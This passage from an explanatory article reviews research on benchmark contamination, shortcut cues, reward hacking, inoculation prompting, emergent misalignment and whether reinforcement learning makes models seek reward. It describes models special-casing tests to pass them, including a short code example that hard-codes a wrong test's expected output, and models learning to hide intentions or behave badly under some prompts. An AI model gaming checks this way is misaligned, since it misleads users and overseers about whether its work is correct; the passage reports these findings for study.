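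The MBPP duplicates look more like ordinary teaching material. They raised accuracy by 7.2 points on the other half of MBPP and by 11.7 points on HumanEval, a separate programming test. Deleting them would make MBPP a better test of unfamiliar problems, but might make the model worse at Python. A filter can therefore improve a benchmark while damaging the training data. SNLI was filtered for a different purpose, to improve the model itself.

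Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a proportion of duplicates that they consider realistic. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test problem. They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four duplicates for each of 125 MuSR problems. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the other half of MuSR than after training on ordinary examples alone. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because its score after ordinary training fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

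That dose is probably too high for most benchmarks. It comes from simple exercises that are unusually common, and Spiesberger and colleagues applied it to a benchmark with no duplicates in the corpus. At that dose, 5% of the training set also comes from a single benchmark.

They recommend that someone release a small model that scores whether two texts are duplicates, for use as a filter. They trained two such classifiers on the judge's labels. The expensive part would be computing the embeddings, which took them two days on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nearly all of that text came from a 1% sample, so embedding the whole pretraining corpus would take about 200 days on the same chips. A large AI company could easily afford this, but most academic groups could not. They also recommend reporting a related benchmark next to each main one, which can be done without access to the training data.

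### Checking the model for the cue

A developer who suspects a particular cue can look for it inside the trained model. Mendelson and Belinkov found that a model can represent a cue without relying on it, so it isn't enough to show that a probe can read the cue. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposes a different measure. It uses two linear probes, one for the correct label and one for the cue, and compares the directions they use:

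entanglement = |*w*₁ · *w*₂| / (‖*w*₁‖ ‖*w*₂‖)

Here *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights of the two probes. The value is 0 if their directions are perpendicular and 1 if they lie along the same line. A high value should mean that changing the cue also pushes the model towards a different label.

Singh fine-tuned Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with a billion parameters, to classify sentiment. In one dataset, negative examples were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. When 99% of the training examples had this cue, accuracy on ordinary text was 49.0% for Llama and 60.2% for Gemma, compared with 93.2% and 91.8% without the cue. In another dataset, the cue was a "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" label at the start. Gemma still scored 84.2% on ordinary text, although a probe could identify the speaker label almost perfectly.

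Entanglement was clearly higher for capitals than for speaker labels, as intended. The measure worked less well for word overlap in MNLI, which Singh also counts as a harmful cue. The plotted values for overlap are in roughly the same range as those for the speaker label, mostly between 0.06 and 0.15. For Llama, the speaker label did more damage than overlap, with a gap of 30 points between tests with and without the cue, compared with 15 for overlap. The measure can therefore detect a very strong shortcut, but a low value doesn't mean that a cue is harmless.

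Singh also added a penalty on entanglement to the training loss. Accuracy without the cue rose by exactly 10.0 points in all four experiments with capitals or word overlap, on two models. Four identical gains are unlikely, so other researchers should repeat the experiments before anyone relies on the size of the gain.

### Memorised answers and reinforcement learning

A shortcut in the pretraining data sometimes has little effect until later training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model by rewarding correct final answers. Researchers found that Qwen2.5-Math got much better at standard maths tests even when the rewards were random or given for wrong answers. Such rewards cannot teach maths, so the improvement must come from something the model could already do or had stored.

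Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Spurious Rewards Paradox* that the model had memorised test answers in pretraining and that the rewards made it retrieve them. During training with incorrect rewards, the 7-billion-parameter version became more certain of the answers in MATH-500, a benchmark it had probably seen, and less certain of the text as a whole. Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, which showed no sign of having memorised the test, became less certain of both. This differs from reward hacking because the model's answers are correct and the check has no flaw to exploit. Filtering the reinforcement-learning data wouldn't help, since the answers came from pretraining.

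Yan and colleagues traced the effect mainly to layers 18 to 20. They reset parts of those layers to their values from before reinforcement learning, then tested the model on questions it had got wrong before that training and right afterwards. Accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on a second contaminated test. On LiveMathBench, a newer test that they consider free of leaks, accuracy stayed at 70%.

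Yan and colleagues then built an audit that needs no retraining. A probe in layer 19 scores each question for signs of memorisation. If the score is high enough, the audit halves the activity of 50 neurons in that layer while the model answers. If this turns a correct answer into a wrong one, they conclude that the correct answer depended on the shortcut.

The probe flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had newly learned to answer, and the model lost 19 of its correct answers. The probe flagged nothing on LiveMathBench or AIME 2025, a maths competition, so those scores did not change.

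This test of a suspicious gain takes few resources, but it needs another control. All 128 answers were correct before the intervention, so disturbing the model could only lower the score. Halving 50 randomly chosen neurons on the same 79 questions would show how many of the 19 losses came from ordinary disruption. The unchanged scores on newer tests don't show that the intervention leaves real reasoning intact, because Yan and colleagues didn't intervene on those tests. They also needed known examples of leaked and unleaked questions to train the probe, so the audit can't find a kind of shortcut that nobody has identified.

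## Filtering out reward hacking, and why it can persist

Reward hacking means scoring well on an automatic check without doing the intended task. Such a check usually covers only part of what the task requires, so reinforcement learning can reward wrong answers as well as memorised correct ones.

Coding tasks offer an easy opportunity. Suppose a model has to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, and the prompt includes a test that expects 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The test is wrong, since the smallest number is 0, so a correct function fails it. But a model can pass by special-casing, which means checking for those exact inputs and returning whatever the test expects:

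```
def min_of_three(x, y, z):
    if (x, y, z) == (10, 20, 0):
        return 20
    return min(x, y, z)
```

The same trick works when the tests are correct. A program that stores the expected output for every visible test will pass them all but fail on almost any other input.

The obvious remedy is to delete such programs from the training data or, in reinforcement learning, to give them no reward. Filtering looks more promising here than it did for NLI, because a special case is visible in the code, whereas you can't tell from an entailed pair whether a model would solve it by word overlap or by understanding it.

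### Training only on honest answers

In 2025, researchers tested whether a filter that caught every hack would be enough. They used coding problems that came with several tests, one of them wrong, and proceeded as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote some reasoning and then a program for each problem. A system prompt told it to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and said it would get no reward otherwise. Under this prompt, 28% of its answers were hacks.
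2. The researchers sampled ten answers per problem and kept an honest one. If all ten were hacks, they dropped the problem.
3. A language model judged which answers were hacks. The researchers also checked by hand and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed, which left 146 examples.
4. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples without the system prompt.

On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original, even though it had trained only on programs that contained no hacks. When the researchers left the system prompt in the training examples, the hacking rate fell. Both runs used the same answers, so the difference must come from removing the prompt.

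A few undetected hacks in the data could have caused part of the increase. But the researchers first saw the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model reasons and then picks between two programs, one of which is special-cased. That version needs no judge, because the choice shows whether the model hacked.

### Reasoning about the tests

The filter checked only the final program, but the model also trained on the reasoning before it. Half of the 146 examples mentioned the tests in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one test was wrong. In the example about the smallest of three numbers, the reasoning identified the wrong test and raised the option of adding a condition to work around it, but the final function was correct.

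Under the original system prompt, the model thought about passing the tests because it was told to. Without the prompt, the examples teach it to think about passing the tests unasked, and it may then act on that thought when it meets a new problem.

The other explanation is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they don't openly express it. This tends to work only when the two models share a base model. To test this explanation, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. After training without the system prompt, GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started at high rates, hacked less. In every model, training without the prompt led to more hacking than training on the same answers with it.

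Subliminal learning therefore can't be the whole explanation. It may contribute, since the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, the model that had written the answers. The mixed results also fit the explanation based on reasoning. Under that explanation, a model that rarely considers hacking learns to consider it, while a model that already frequently hacks has less to learn from the reasoning and more from the honest programs.

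The most useful missing experiment is to train on the programs alone. If hacking still rose, the reasoning could not be the cause. When readers suggested this experiment, the researchers agreed it would be valuable. One could also delete every example whose reasoning mentions the tests, but that would remove half of this dataset, including examples that only make harmless remarks about checking a solution. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks innocent is riskier, because the model could learn to hide its intentions.

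The experiment shows that a filter can remove every bad outcome and still leave data that makes the bad behaviour more common, even on the same kind of task. Down-weighting hacked answers would miss the same problem if the weights depended only on the final program. Filtering still worked as intended when the prompt stayed in place, and without the prompt, training on hacked answers caused even more hacking than training on honest ones.

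It also required an unusual mismatch between the prompt that produced the answers and the prompt used in training. The researchers say this is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. They worry more broadly that any training that makes a model reason more about hacking could have a similar effect, however accurately the developers label the results.

One of their comparisons makes the effect sound larger than it is. They report that the filtered data without the prompt caused nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on only hacks. But the system prompt in the ordinary training still asked for hacks, so the model could learn to hack when told to, which probably limited how much it hacked without that instruction.

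### Asking for the hack during training

Inoculation prompting uses this effect on purpose. Developers train the model on prompts that include an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, then leave that instruction out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method in four settings, all using supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers.

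To study reward hacking, they replaced every solution in a set of short Python exercises with one that hard-codes the output of the visible test. In one version, the added instruction was that the code "should only work on the provided test case". They trained Qwen 2, a 7-billion-parameter model that had not yet learned to follow instructions, and tested its programs on the visible test and two hidden ones.

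Inoculation raised the share of correct programs and lowered the share of hacks compared with training on the same data without an instruction. With two of the four instructions, Qwen 2 wrote more correct programs than before training, even though every solution it had trained on was a hack. Wichers and colleagues think it still learned from those solutions how to write correct syntax and follow a request. When half of the solutions were correct, all four instructions produced a better model than the original.

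An instruction unrelated to hacking, such as one forbidding C#, worked much worse. So the benefit depends on the instruction's content and doesn't come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

Filtering the version with only hacked solutions would have left nothing to train on. Inoculation also doesn't require labeling which examples are hacks. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of task performance when they added the instructions to clean data, so a developer could probably use the method on a mixture of clean and hacked examples without sorting them first.

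### A planted cue in restaurant reviews

Wichers and colleagues also tested the method on an artifact like those in NLI. They trained Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. They selected the training data so that reviews mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and all others had 0, 1 or 2. Each prompt also listed the topics of the review, which made the cue easier to learn. The test data reversed this link, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

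The inoculation instruction described the cue, for example, "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." The experiment covered six versions, with results averaged over at least ten training runs. The best version recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the cue. Even the worst did substantially better than leaving training unchanged and adding a warning only at test time. Instructions that named the wrong cue, such as food or shoe size, did much worse than those that named the right one.

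The loss function suggests why this works. If the ratings within each group are equally common, guessing among all five gives a loss of 1.61. Knowing the cue lowers the loss to 0.69 on reviews that mention ambiance (two possible ratings) and 1.10 on the others (three possible ratings). A model that follows the instruction can achieve this lower loss before learning anything from the examples. It can then reduce the remaining loss by reading the review, for instance to tell a 3 from a 4. The instruction does much the same job as the weak model in product of experts.

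This explanation is incomplete. An instruction giving the exact ratings for each group did slightly worse than one saying only that ambiance reviews have higher sentiment, although the explanation implies that the exact ratings should work best. Stating the link as a fact also worked better than telling the model to give those reviews higher ratings.

In a second version, the cue was any mention of food, and the prompts didn't list the topics. Inoculation again did significantly better than all the alternatives tested. But someone still had to know the cue to write the instruction, and a hand-built weak model has the same limitation.

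### Choosing an instruction

Wichers and colleagues propose choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. They give a simple mathematical argument for this. Let *b* be how often the original model shows the behaviour under an ordinary prompt, *s* how often it does so under the instruction, and *d* how often the training answers show it. If training with the instruction brings the model into line with the data, then afterwards the rate under an ordinary prompt is

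*b* + *k*(*d* − *s*)

where *k* measures how fully a change learned under the instruction carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose a model normally hacks 5% of the time, every training answer is a hack, and *k* is 1. An instruction that makes the original model hack 90% of the time leaves only 10 points to learn, so the rate rises to 15%. With an instruction that produces hacks only half the time, it rises to 55%.

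In the restaurant review test, instructions that brought out the cue more strongly tended to inoculate better, with a correlation of 0.90 across the instructions tried. In three other tests, the correlations were between 0.57 and 0.69.

Qwen 2 doesn't fit the formula. None of the instructions made the original model hack, so the formula predicts that inoculation wouldn't help, but it did. The model may have learned to follow the instruction during training, which the formula doesn't account for.

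The formula also implies that inoculation should fail when the instruction brings out the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief. When they asked for brevity during training, the model became almost as playful as it did under ordinary training but picked up almost none of the brevity. When they instead used answers that were both empathetic and playful and asked for playfulness, the model learned neither trait. Playful answers also tend to be empathetic, so the instruction had already produced much of the empathy that training was meant to teach. Word overlap in NLI could cause the same problem, because an instruction to rely on it would also bring out some correct judgements.

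### What inoculation costs

Small changes in wording can greatly change an instruction's effect. In another setting, Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on maths problems where the user proposes a solution that is always correct. The answers praise the user and then work through the problem, so the model can learn to agree with whatever the user says. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this habit, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. Instructions to praise the user made the model praise less, but it still agreed with wrong solutions. Most of the instructions that worked also slightly lowered accuracy on the maths problems.

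Inoculation also seemed less effective when training ran for more steps in early experiments on reward hacking and on toxic replies to Reddit posts. Wichers and colleagues suspect that the model gradually stops interpreting the instruction as it did at first, and they suggest mixing in general instruction-following data.

In two of the six models tested, inoculation also made the model more likely to show the unwanted behaviour on request. Llama 3 relied more on the ambiance cue when the test prompt told it to. Qwen 2.5 hacked more when asked to and complied more often with unrelated harmful requests. This is a plausible side effect of training a model repeatedly on bad requests paired with bad answers.

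A more serious problem is that the behaviour can return without a request. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) independently developed the same method in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They applied it to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. A model trained on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" behaved much better in standard tests than one trained without that prompt.

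*Conditional misalignment* (2026) repeated this training with GPT-4.1 and tested the model under a wider range of system prompts. It still gave misaligned answers under some benign prompts, so a standard test with no system prompt would overstate how well inoculation had worked. The training seems to have tied the behaviour to a broader set of contexts than the instruction alone, without removing it, much as product of experts left the overlap cue inside BERT.

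Wichers and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its own answers and may discover new hacks. Other researchers have adapted the idea to that setting. The model writes its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and is then trained on them as if they were answers to a more permissive prompt. This reduced several kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and writing code designed only to pass the tests. In the 146-example experiment, the switch went the other way, from a permissive prompt to a neutral one, and hacking increased.

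### Whether varied training favours reward seeking

All these methods target a behaviour that someone can describe. Adding variety to the training data doesn't require such a description, and it has helped against several of the shortcuts in earlier experiments. Frydenlund's models, for example, learned the path-star task once the arms varied in length. But if a model learns to work out what earns reward and then does that, variety doesn't make its strategy fail, because every reinforcement-learning task has a reward.

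*Physics of RL* studies the problem with a simplified mathematical model. In each answer, the language model either reasons about how to earn reward or works directly on the task. If reasoning about reward succeeds more often, training makes it more common. Both approaches also improve with practice. Reasoning about reward starts out rare, so the direct approach gets most of the practice, and its success rate may catch up before reasoning about reward has spread.

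Adding more environments (tasks with their own checks) can favor reward seeking over direct skills, because progress in one environment carries over to others. In simulations that assumed reward seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as direct skills, it became more likely as the number of environments grew. The rarer it was at the start, the more environments it needed to win out. This relationship was nearly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting frequency multiplied the required number of environments by about the same factor.

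The simulated results depend heavily on those assumptions. The simulations also treat reward seeking as all or nothing and assume that getting better at a task directly doesn't help a model that reasons about reward. The post warns against taking the details seriously before anyone has tested them on language models.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more formal framework. It breaks down changes in a trait's frequency during reinforcement learning into separate, measurable training pressures, and the team tested it on several training setups. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

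Fixing the amount of compute matters because adding environments then reduces how much the model practices in each one. If 10,000 updates are split evenly, ten environments get 1,000 each, while 1,000 environments get ten each. Ten updates may be too few for the model to learn a method specific to one environment, but all 10,000 still give it practice at a strategy that works everywhere.

Useful general skills such as arithmetic also carry over between tasks, as a commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out, and they have nothing to do with seeking reward. Variety should therefore reduce reliance on narrow tricks, but whether honest skill or reward seeking replaces them depends on which gets more reward. Accurate checks still matter for that reason, though the 146-example experiment shows that they aren't always enough.

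Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model seek reward, but the effect doesn't appear in every model. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of training and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The two models differ in too many ways to say why the results differ. Neither study tests the prediction about variety, because both varied how much reinforcement learning a model had received, not how diverse it was.
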